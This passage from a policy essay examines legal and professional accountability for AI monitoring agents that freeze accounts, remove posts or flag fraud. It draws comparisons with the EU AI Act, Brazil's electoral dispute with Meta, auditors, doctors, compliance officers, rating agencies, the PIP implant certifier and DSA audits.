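| An employer monitors workers' performance and behaviour | Yes |
| A school watches for cheating in exams | Yes |
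| Police assess the risk that someone will commit a crime | Yes, and the Act bans it if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| A bank looks for financial fraud | No, the entry on credit scoring expressly leaves it out |
| A bank looks for money laundering | Not on the list |
| A platform moderates posts and accounts | Not on the list |
| An AI company scans conversations for threats | Not on the list, unless it does so on behalf of the police |

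The Dutch model would therefore be high-risk today, but the agents that acted against the phone seller and the toy shop would not. Leaving those agents out is defensible because other laws cover platforms and banks, including the complaint rights in the DSA. Still, it is odd that the Act attaches more duties to software that watches for cheating in an exam than to software that can close a business's only bank account.

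A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check its input data, monitor its operation and keep the logs. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or support decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties of care. The exception is that a deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk must stop using it.

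The minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. A parent who challenged a benefit decision a year later might find that the log no longer existed, unless another law required the authority to keep it.

Reed and colleagues argue that the Act encourages box-ticking, because a regulator can confirm that a test took place without checking whether it made anyone safer. They add that procedures suited to credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation. That example is not very convincing, because moderation is not on the high-risk list. The larger problem for most monitoring agents is that the Act requires so little of them.

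The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. Until December 2027, the main laws that apply to a benefits office using an agent are those on data protection and discrimination, which did not stop the Dutch tax authority in time.

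### What Brazil's electoral court got from Meta

Brazil's electoral court gave Meta 72 hours to show that it was treating Lula and Bolsonaro equally before the runoff of 25 October 2026, and Meta missed the deadline. On 19 October, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave it another 24 hours and doubled the threatened fine to 1 million reais a day (about $200,000), according to Correio do Brasil's *TSE exige informações da Meta sobre campanhas eleitorais* (2026). He asked how Meta's recommendation systems worked and how far each campaign's adverts had reached. He also asked for its investigations into possible networks of fake accounts, and for information on posts that needed a label because they were made or altered with AI. Lula's and Bolsonaro's campaigns had filed similar complaints.

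On 22 October, another judge gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they use AI, distribute political content, handle election adverts and remove posts. Xinhua's *Brazil's electoral court seeks explanations from Meta, X ahead of runoff* (2026) reports a threatened fine of 500,000 reais a day for each company.

The dispute produced some specific answers from Meta. *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports that the company blamed one global fault for freezing view counts on Instagram videos and another for disrupting adverts. Meta also admitted that its AI tool had briefly refused to make some images of Lula while still making them of Bolsonaro. It did not explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's channels, a practice the court had ruled illegal. According to *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026), Meta said about 70%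 of its measures against Lula's accounts followed court orders.

On 10 November, more than two weeks after the vote, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million) for incomplete answers. JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026) reports Bellizze's complaint that Meta's claims were hard to check because some of the information was in a foreign language and some consisted of aggregate figures or generic statements. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, reports that the fine covers nine days, which would fit three days at 500,000 reais and six at 1 million. The money goes to a public fund for political parties, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026). The court has not decided whether Meta favoured anyone, although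 that headline attributes the fine to unequal treatment. Meta denies favouring anyone, and the investigation continues with no date for a ruling.

The $1.5 million fine was too small to deter Meta, which took in that much roughly every four minutes in 2025, on revenue of about $200 billion. Under the DSA, the European Commission can charge a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, or up to about $27 million a day for Meta.

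A larger fine might have produced fuller answers, but some of the questions were too broad. A court that asks how a recommendation system works will probably get a general description. Bellizze could have learned more from a list of every restriction on either campaign, showing the rule applied, the time and whether a person had reviewed it. The court could then have counted the restrictions on each side and checked a sample before the vote.

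## Comparison with auditors, doctors and other professionals

The Brazilian judges questioned a company about its systems. When an auditor or a doctor gets a case wrong, a court or licensing body can also question the person who decided it and bar them from doing the work again.

### The parts of professional accountability

Cranefield and Oren cite Day and Klein's account of the basic bargain, in which members of a profession get a monopoly over its work and, in return, their professional body polices their competence. The bargain has eight main parts, all of which apply to a radiologist.

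A radiologist needs a licence before she reads scans, which keeps out people who can't do the job. Competent radiologists set the standard she has to meet, because a judge can't tell from a scan what she ought to have seen. She owes her duties to a named patient, who can therefore complain or sue. She has to keep records so that someone else can check her work later.

If a doctor falls short of professional standards, her licensing board can discipline her, for instance by ordering her to retrain, even if nobody was harmed. A patient she has injured can often sue her personally, which gives her a reason to be careful. In many places she must carry insurance, so that a patient who wins a case against her can be paid. The board can also take away her licence, which protects patients at other hospitals that might have hired her.

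The licence also gives her some independence from her employer. If a hospital tells her to read 200 scans an hour, she has a selfish reason to refuse, because she could lose her licence by obeying and the hospital couldn't restore it.

### Auditors: who may sue over a missed fraud

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and courts have argued since the nineteenth century about how much fraud auditors should catch. In 1896, the English Court of Appeal excused the auditors of a cotton mill whose manager had overstated its stock for years. One judge called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Modern standards require auditors to be more suspicious and to seek "reasonable assurance" that neither fraud nor error has materially distorted the accounts. But a missed fraud doesn't prove that the audit was careless, because managers can forge documents and collude.

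Even a careless auditor isn't liable to everyone who relied on the accounts. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent, and gave it 32 copies to show lenders and others. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because allowing it would have exposed auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud if the auditors had certified the accounts without genuinely believing in them.

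The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought a company whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had made a loss. The court held that the auditors owed a duty to the company and to its shareholders as a body, but not to an investor deciding whether to buy shares. Under *Caparo*, a new duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the parties, and a result that is fair, just and reasonable. Some American states give more protection to people who the auditor knew would rely on the accounts.

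These limits suit missed dangers much better than wrong flags. If a marketplace's agent misses a scam, nobody can say in advance how many buyers will lose money. When it closes the phone seller's account, it harms one identifiable person, who loses roughly the income from her business. Ultramares could also have investigated the importer for itself or refused to lend, whereas the seller had no way to avoid the agent. A platform that closes a million accounts may still face a large bill, but it can count the closures and insure against the mistakes.

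### Doctors who screen patients

In English law, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, a rule that dates from *Bolam* (1957). Since *Bolitho* (1997), a court can reject the profession's opinion if it has no logical basis. American courts also rely mainly on expert witnesses to establish what a competent doctor would have done.

A professional can miss something and still meet the standard. In a 2013 experiment by Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small nodules, and 20 of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Anyone who knows about the gorilla sees it immediately. A missed tumour should therefore be judged by what a competent radiologist would have seen without knowing the outcome. The phone seller's case could be judged the same way. Ten experienced fraud investigators could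 read her file without learning who she was or what happened next, and if nine would have left the account open, the agent fell below the professional standard.

*Penney v. East Kent Health Authority* (1999) concerned three women who developed cervical cancer after laboratory screeners reported their smears as negative. The screeners had to pass on anything doubtful, but were not required to diagnose cancer. The Court of Appeal held them negligent because no reasonable screener could have been absolutely confident that the slides were clear.

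Requiring a screener to refer every slide they can't clear is demanding, but it works because a second look does the patient little harm. The same rule would suit an agent that picks out threatening conversations for trained staff to read. It would be a very bad rule for an agent that closes accounts, because the agent would close every account it couldn't clear.

### Compliance officers and personal penalties

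Compliance officers at banks are the closest human equivalent of a monitoring agent. They don't usually need a licence as doctors do, but they can face personal penalties. In the UK, a bank's nominated officer can go to prison for up to five years for failing to pass on a suspicion of money laundering.

The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram. It alleged that he had failed to cut off outlets involved in fraud and to ensure that the company reported them. In 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

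A later case is even closer to the problem of agents because it involved a limit set on monitoring software. U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its software could produce, partly because it had too few people to investigate them. The bank's own tests showed that it was missing suspicious payments, and it stopped running the tests. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former senior risk officer, $450,000 for his part in the failure. He was held responsible for the cap even though he hadn't judged any of the missed payments. The person who sets an agent's threshold could be held responsible in the same way.

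Using too little automation can also be an offence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that Australian authorities penalised the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown for lacking adequate automated monitoring.

Like the fines on banks, these penalties overwhelmingly punish missed dangers. The officer owes the state a duty to report, while a customer whose payment she stops usually has no comparable claim against her. US institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, and bankers have long complained that fear of penalties leads banks to report harmless customers.

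### Content moderators, who hold no licence

Human moderators have almost none of the eight parts. Nobody licenses them, no board hears complaints about them, and a user rarely learns who removed her post. Their employer, often a contractor for the platform, keeps the records and answers for their mistakes.

Content moderators can lose their jobs for making mistakes. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook wanted moderators at a contractor in Phoenix to be 95% accurate, and that a handful of errors in a week could get someone fired. But a moderator fired in Phoenix could start at another platform the next month, and the user whose post she had wrongly removed would hear nothing about the firing.

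So a platform that replaces moderators with an agent gives up much less professional accountability than a hospital that replaces radiologists with one. The phone seller never had a moderation board to complain to, but she does lose the chance that a worker would notice a bad rule and object to it.

### How well professionals are really held to account

Most professional mistakes have no legal consequences. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) examined the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals and found 280 who had been harmed by negligent care. Eight of them made a claim. Adjusted to represent the whole state, the share who claimed was under 2%. The data come from 1984, but patients still often can't tell whether an illness or a doctor made them worse.

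Malpractice law reaches roughly the right result in the claims people bring, though it is much worse at identifying victims. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims. Patients received money in 73% of the cases involving an injury from an error and in 28% of those involving an injury without one.

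Discipline is also inconsistent. In 2011, the campaign group Public Citizen found that state medical boards had taken no action against 55% of 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their clinical privileges. Some of those cases may not have justified a penalty from the board, but hospitals don't restrict or remove privileges lightly.

External auditors detected only 3% of the frauds in a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, while tips exposed 43%. Many of those frauds were too small to distort a company's accounts, so the 3% understates auditors' performance. US inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. But inspectors target risky audits, and a deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong.

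Platforms reverse many contested decisions in the EU, which makes them look surprisingly good compared with medicine, where few injured patients even make a claim. However, reopening an account costs a platform much less than an injury costs a doctor. It would be a mistake to hold agents to an ideal standard that no profession has met.

### Which parts carry over to an agent

| Part | What replaces it for a monitoring agent | Main weakness |
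|---|---|---|
| Licence | Testing and certification before use | The result covers one version with one set of instructions |
| Standard set by peers | Specialists judge a sample of its decisions | Specialists disagree, and other models may share the agent's errors |
| Duties to named people | Duties of the deployer | The deployer writes the contract |
| Records | Logs that the deployer keeps | The company under investigation holds the evidence |
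| Discipline | An order to correct the agent or narrow its powers | The order changes the software but doesn't deter it |
| Personal liability | Liability of the deployer, the developer or a named manager | Nobody who decided the case can be sued |
| Insurance | The deployer's or developer's policy | The policy may exclude AI |
| Removal from practice | Withdrawal of approval | The same model can return under another name |

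Deployers can take on duties, record-keeping, liability and insurance for an agent fairly easily, because companies already have all four for their employees' work. Testing can even improve on a professional licence, because an agent can take a 10,000-case exam after each update, which would be impractical for a medical student every time she learned something new.

Withdrawing an agent's approval is a more powerful sanction than striking off a doctor, which can make it harder to use. A hospital can replace a radiologist who loses her licence, but if a third of a country's banks use the same agent, they would all lose it on the same day. A regulator that hasn't required the banks to keep a replacement ready may hesitate to withdraw approval even when the agent is clearly failing.

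Deterrence and the independence to refuse depend on a person with something to lose. Training may lead a model to reject an improper instruction, but the deployer can then switch to a more compliant model. A hospital can also replace a radiologist who refuses such an instruction, but the replacement would risk their own licence by following it.

The obvious way to make someone accountable for an agent's work is to put a professional's licence at risk. She can't review a million decisions, but she can approve the tests, the agent's decision threshold and each major update, and she could lose the right to do such work if she approved something reckless. She would also need the power to switch the agent off, because otherwise her employer could blame her for decisions she couldn't stop.

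*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) asks what a credential certifies when its holder didn't make the judgement. Among other things, it suggests a credential that makes the holder strictly liable for the AI outputs she signs. That would be harsh on someone who signs for a monitoring agent. She would owe money for every wrong freeze among a million decisions, and no sensible person would sign unless the bank agreed to pay. The money would then come from the bank, as before, but she could still lose her licence.

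### Proposals to license AI

Medicine has the most developed proposals. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, suggest licensing AI in roughly the way states license clinicians. According to a table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a system would pass "AI national board examinations" and then work under supervision in an accredited centre, a kind of residency. Each hospital would decide which of the licensed tasks to allow. A digital board would rerun the tests every year, hear complaints, order corrections, suspend systems and publish a list of those it had disciplined.

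The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks, and the developer for lower-risk tasks that the AI performs more independently. This wouldn't transfer well to the phone seller's platform, because the deployer decided how independent the agent would be, and the developer would be held liable for that decision. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, lists among the main difficulties defining the responsible parties and finding regulators with enough expertise.

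Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a bill drafted for state legislatures, would let states license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without a person supervising each case. A company would normally hold a provisional licence for two years, then get a full one if it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". It would have to carry malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000, appoint a medical director and report on its performance every year. The state could fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence.

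On paper this covers nearly all of the eight parts, but several are weak. If the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company can get a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. Any rule that materially restricts these services needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. The company must keep a snapshot of each version of its system for two years, but not the parts it can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which in many agents is the component that made the decision.

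In Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), Azra Bihorac objects to the bill's whole design. A doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine and ask to explain a choice, while the bill's licence binds a company. The medical director, the only doctor the bill requires, isn't automatically liable for what the AI does. The objection is strong in medicine but weaker in moderation, where the worker never held a licence and a licensed company would be an improvement for the phone seller.

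Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association (AMA) answers "Not AI", but it accepts a narrower licence that would authorise a system for a defined clinical task without licensing it to practise medicine. In December, the Federation of State Medical Boards called for doctor-level standards for autonomous clinical AI, but state boards would first have to adopt its recommendations (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*).

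Utah's experience shows how hard it is to agree on a standard for medical AI. The state is testing a Doctronic system that helps renew prescriptions, with a licensed practitioner still authorising every request. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a system that detects sepsis, and said nobody knows.

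*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that the law will have to act on AIs directly by licensing them, giving them duties and seizing their assets. A capable agent would avoid harmful conduct if the penalty got in the way of its goal. However, penalizing a different AI would not deter the one that caused the harm, so the law would first need a way to tell agents apart. This is difficult when a moderation agent runs as thousands of identical copies and gets a new prompt every week. The simplest solution is to license the whole combination of model, instructions, tools and permitted actions, and to require a new test when any of them changes significantly.

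Another approach is to set a professional standard without requiring a licence. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a developer takes reasonable care by designing the agent to check with its user at important points, such as before an action that is irreversible or would harm a third party. Yao prefers this to judging whether the agent's outputs were reasonable, which would take machine learning expertise that most judges and juries lack.

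That worry seems exaggerated for monitoring agents. A fraud investigator can tell a court that repaired phones are cheap, and the court doesn't need to understand a neural network to follow this. Yao's standard would help the seller by making the agent pause before the closure, but the agent would consult the platform rather than her, and the platform might approve every request.

Licences make the most sense for agents that can freeze money, close business accounts or report people to the police. Requiring a licence for every comment filter would be stricter than any rule human moderators have faced, and small forums would probably stop moderating or buy the same few approved products.

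### When a professional relies on an agent

A professional can make a mistake by following an agent when it is wrong or by overriding it when it is right. In both cases, the sensible way to judge the decision is to ask what a competent colleague would have done with the same information, including information about the agent's reliability.

A professional's accountability for relying on an AI's mistake depends greatly on how easily they could have checked its output. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. The lawyers could have looked up each case in minutes. A doctor may have no comparable way to discover that an AI used incomplete laboratory results, an example the American Medical Association gives in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

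*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the standard also changes as a profession adopts a tool. A bank analyst might be prudent to ignore a new fraud detector in its first month but negligent to ignore it after five years of good results. A profession also can't protect itself by refusing to adopt new tools. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most of the industry had none either.

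People who wrongly override a machine seem to be judged more harshly than those who make the same mistake without one. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Of those told that an AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient. The figure was 56% when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate, so the gap in court might be smaller.

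If reviewers expect this treatment, they will approve flags they doubt, out of legal self-protection as well as automation bias. In the experiment, jurors were more lenient when told how often the AI raised false alarms. A reviewer's record should therefore show the agent's precision as well as its verdict. If most of the agent's flags are wrong, a reviewer who dismisses one that turns out to be right hasn't obviously been careless.

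The AMA wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and others to be responsible for the errors of any product they require doctors to use. This second demand is reasonable, because a hospital that gives a doctor no choice has made the decision for her. Software companies often try to shift responsibility onto doctors by contract. FindLaw's text of *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), an Alabama case over a man's death, describes heart-screening software that labelled results normal or abnormal. A witness for the software's supplier testified that the company didn't exercise clinical judgement. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left the final decisions to doctors. A similar clause would make little sense for an agent that freezes accounts on its own, since no professional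 makes the final decision.

The proposed legal protection for doctors is riskier. If it covered a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation but not one who reasonably overrode a right one, it would encourage doctors to follow recommendations against their own judgment. The law should protect either doctor if a competent colleague might have made the same choice, and it should apply the same test to the bank analyst who releases the toy shop's money.

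## Comparison with rating agencies, certifiers and other institutions

A colleague can judge the bank analyst's decision because one person made it. At the phone seller's platform, several people may each have made a small part of the decision. Suppose a policy writer, thinking of new phones, told the agent to treat low prices as a sign of fraud. An engineer gave it a tool that looks up average prices. A manager let it close accounts at 70% suspicion because scams were rising. Each choice was defensible, but together they led the agent to close an honest seller's account.

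### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". He argued that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for a government decision because so many officials contribute to it. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person could have known. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, because that hides the differences between them. He preferred to judge each official by their own contribution. In 2014, he added that people should also be responsible for how an organisation is designed. At the platform, that responsibility would belong to someone whose job includes asking how the policy, the price tool and the threshold work together.

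The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. One of her cases was Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safety locks and a manufacturer that was slow to believe reports of the overdoses. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: people treat errors as unavoidable bugs, blame the computer, and own software while disclaiming liability for it.

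AI agents can increase the number of parties involved. Each company in a supply chain can blame another, which an interviewee in Nguyen and colleagues' study compared to Boeing blaming a supplier. The researchers also worry that when agents start other agents, the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. This would make a platform's logs much longer, but the seller would still know which company to complain to.

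### Can a group be responsible?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be responsible for its actions, in addition to any responsibility its members have. Part of their argument comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a panel of three moderators may close an account only if the prices are suspicious and the panel has ruled out an innocent explanation.

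| Moderator | Are the prices suspicious? | Is an innocent explanation ruled out? | Should the account be closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on closure, the account stays open even though a majority accepts each of the two grounds for closing it. If the panel votes on each ground and then applies the rule, it can give consistent reasons, but it closes an account that two of its three members would have left open. An organisation that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes make decisions that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement is not simply the sum of its members' judgements.

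They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Most companies meet these conditions. A platform can investigate the seller's complaint, recognise that its rule is bad and change it. If groups couldn't be responsible, people could also set up organisations that did harm for which nobody was fully to blame.

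List extended this view to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies are already non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people, and there are legal ways to deal with them. He tentatively argues that an AI system could also be responsible if it were able to make moral judgements and act on them. Until AI systems can do this, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if someone had taken on liability for it. The liability requirement would help the toy shop more than any theory of machine morality, because it only requires that the bank or an insurer has agreed to pay.

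AI agents resemble companies in one way, since an agent's decision, like the panel's, may match nobody's wishes. But unlike a company, an agent has no assets except those its deployer gives it. A company also continues to exist when its staff leave, so if it wrongly closed an account in March, it is still liable in September. A platform that used an AI agent may have been running a thousand copies of the model in March and may have replaced it by September.

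Agents and companies differ less in their ability to respond to reasons. An agent can follow the seller's argument about repaired phones, perhaps better than a tired manager can, but only the company can commit itself to a new rule. So an agent is more like a department than a whole company, since the customer sues the company even when a department made the bad decision.

### Why the law makes gatekeepers pay

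The law also holds companies liable for other people's wrongdoing. In 1986, the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman described a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. Money launderers need banks, for example, and scammers need marketplaces. The launderer may be abroad, anonymous or penniless, so the state threatens to fine the bank, which is easy to find and able to pay.

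Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability would probably work only under four conditions:

1. The wrongdoing is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter enough of it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for a way around.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

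Laundering meets the first two. It meets the third only partly, because a launderer whom one bank rejects can try another. Monitoring agents help most with the fourth, since they make it cheap to check every payment. But if they wrongly freeze thousands of accounts, they only move the cost from the bank to its customers, so any judgement about "reasonable cost" should include the customers' losses.

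### When gatekeepers block too much

Suppose a bank earns $m$ from a customer and expects to pay a penalty $F$ if the customer turns out to be a launderer. If $p$ is the probability of laundering, the bank does better to turn the customer away when

$$p > \frac{m}{F}$$

If a bank earns €200 from an honest customer and pays a €100,000 penalty for serving a launderer, its financial interest is to refuse anyone whose risk of laundering is above 0.2%. Among customers at that threshold, it turns away 499 honest people for each launderer. If losing an account costs an honest customer €5,000 and stopping a launderer prevents €100,000 of harm, refusal does more good than harm only when the risk is above about 4.8%. The bank therefore refuses customers with a risk between 0.2% and 4.8%, even though refusing them does more harm than good.

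If the bank also had to pay honest customers the €5,000, its own threshold would rise to about 5%. That strengthens the case for compensation, because the bank would consider both kinds of error without a regulator having to set its threshold.

Gatekeepers sometimes cut off legitimate users to avoid liability. In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of most of its money-transfer customers, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families used to receive money from relatives. The High Court in London ordered the bank to keep Dahabshiil's account open until a trial, and the two sides later settled. In March 2018, the US Congress passed a law that exposed websites to liability for facilitating prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its American personal ads section, including ordinary dating adverts.

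Agents could make this better or worse. A bank that can't afford to examine each money-transfer firm may drop them all. An agent could check each firm's papers for a few cents, but it can also refuse a million customers for almost nothing. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook, which showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. A company that fears punishment for leaving terrorist content online, and faces none for deleting harmless Arabic posts, has little reason to fix such errors.

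### Rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Like a monitoring agent, it judges huge numbers of cases, and its mistakes spread because so many people rely on the same few agencies. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the market, and since the 1970s most of their fees had come from the companies whose debt they rated.

During the American housing boom, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to thousands of securities built from home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities. The agencies' models had underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, so thousands of ratings that had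 seemed independent proved wrong at the same time.

When investors sued, the rating agencies argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, which the First Amendment protects like a newspaper editorial. The argument has some merit, because an estimate that a bond has a 5% chance of default may still have been right even if the bond defaults. American courts had often accepted this defence, but in 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected it for ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors.

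The US government sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it had promised independent ratings while adjusting its methods to win business. S&P argued that its statements about independence were too general for anyone to rely on. It settled for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled similar claims for $864 million in 2017, both without admitting that they had broken the law.

An Australian court went further in 2012, after a group of local councils lost almost all the money they had invested in complex notes that S&P had rated AAA. The court held that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. S&P had accepted a key figure about market volatility from the bank that created the notes instead of calculating it itself. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014.

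A platform could try the same defence for a label such as "scam, 70%", which is also an opinion, but not for closing the account, which is an action. The defence would fit a company that only sells fraud scores to banks, although the SCHUFA ruling suggests that EU courts would consider how heavily the banks rely on the scores.

In 2013, the EU made rating agencies liable to investors and issuers under Article 35a of its rating regulation. An investor has to prove that the agency broke one of a list of rules, intentionally or through gross negligence, and that this affected the rating. The investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating and lost money because of it. This is so hard to prove that the rule has produced hardly any litigation. A similar rule for monitoring agents would do little for the phone seller, who would have to prove gross negligence without being able to see how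 the platform works internally.

In July 2010 the US Congress exposed rating agencies to stricter liability by removing an exemption that had protected them when issuers quoted their ratings in official documents. The agencies responded by forbidding issuers to quote them. New securities backed by car loans and other debts couldn't be sold without quoting ratings, so the Securities and Exchange Commission backed down the day after the law was signed and said it would not enforce the requirement to include them. If most banks depended on one developer's model, that developer could similarly respond to stricter liability by threatening to withdraw it.

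### The certifier in the PIP case

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required an outside body to certify its products, and PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, in 1997. TÜV inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but PIP knew when they were coming and hid the evidence. TÜV never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

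French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. At least 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013. Because the company had gone bankrupt, TÜV was the main defendant with money.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must do everything necessary once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law, so two women with identical implants could have very different chances of receiving it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim for €40,000 that year, whereas the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

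The EU's medical device rules, which have applied since May 2021, require certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Unannounced tests would also make sense for monitoring agents, because a platform can show a certifier one version of its agent and run another, just as PIP documented one gel and used another in its implants. An inspector could open ten ordinary-looking accounts, list cheap repaired phones and see how the live system treats the listings.

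### Who audits the platforms

Under Article 37 of the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Nineteen providers published the first audit reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The duty is spreading to AI companies. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

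KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 services' reports from late 2025. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly describing its own work. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although auditors gave a positive opinion on 79% of the individual duties and a negative one on only 6%. Because nearly every service fails, the overall opinion does little to distinguish careful platforms from careless ones.

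The findings on particular duties are more useful:

| Duty under the DSA | What auditors found in the 2025 reports |
|---|---|
| Enforce the terms diligently and proportionately (Article 14(4)) | No negative opinions |
| Tell people who report illegal content what was decided and how to challenge it (Article 16(5)) | 43% negative, up from 15% a year earlier |
| Tell people promptly how their complaint was decided (Article 20(5)) | 24% negative, up from 15% |
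| Never decide complaints solely by automated means (Article 20(6)) | No negative opinions |
| Publish staffing and accuracy figures by language (Article 42(2)) | Three negative opinions and seven with comments |

The requirement of diligent enforcement matters most to the phone seller, and every platform passed it. KPMG explains that these results were based mostly on processes and controls that other articles cover. Evidence that a process works does not show how many closures were wrong. Measuring that would require a fresh review of a random sample.

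The finding of no problems with automated complaint decisions is also hard to reconcile with the many users who believe no human read their appeal. An auditor would learn more by checking response times than by confirming that a team exists.

Auditors found gaps in the figures on AI moderation. Some platforms left out accuracy and error rates for their automated tools, or didn't break them down by language. Some statements of reasons didn't mention automation. Auditors also examined the duty to tell the police about threats to life. They found delays and keyword lists that missed threats, and recommended automating detection and escalation. Platforms that follow this advice should also measure their false reports.

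The next round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that companies now consider generative AI in every area of risk. Most of the examples concern AI as a source of harmful material, such as fake reviews on the shopping site AliExpress. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million AI-generated videos in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Without knowing how many videos it missed or mislabelled, nobody can tell whether this is a good result. Scott and Jahangir warn that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

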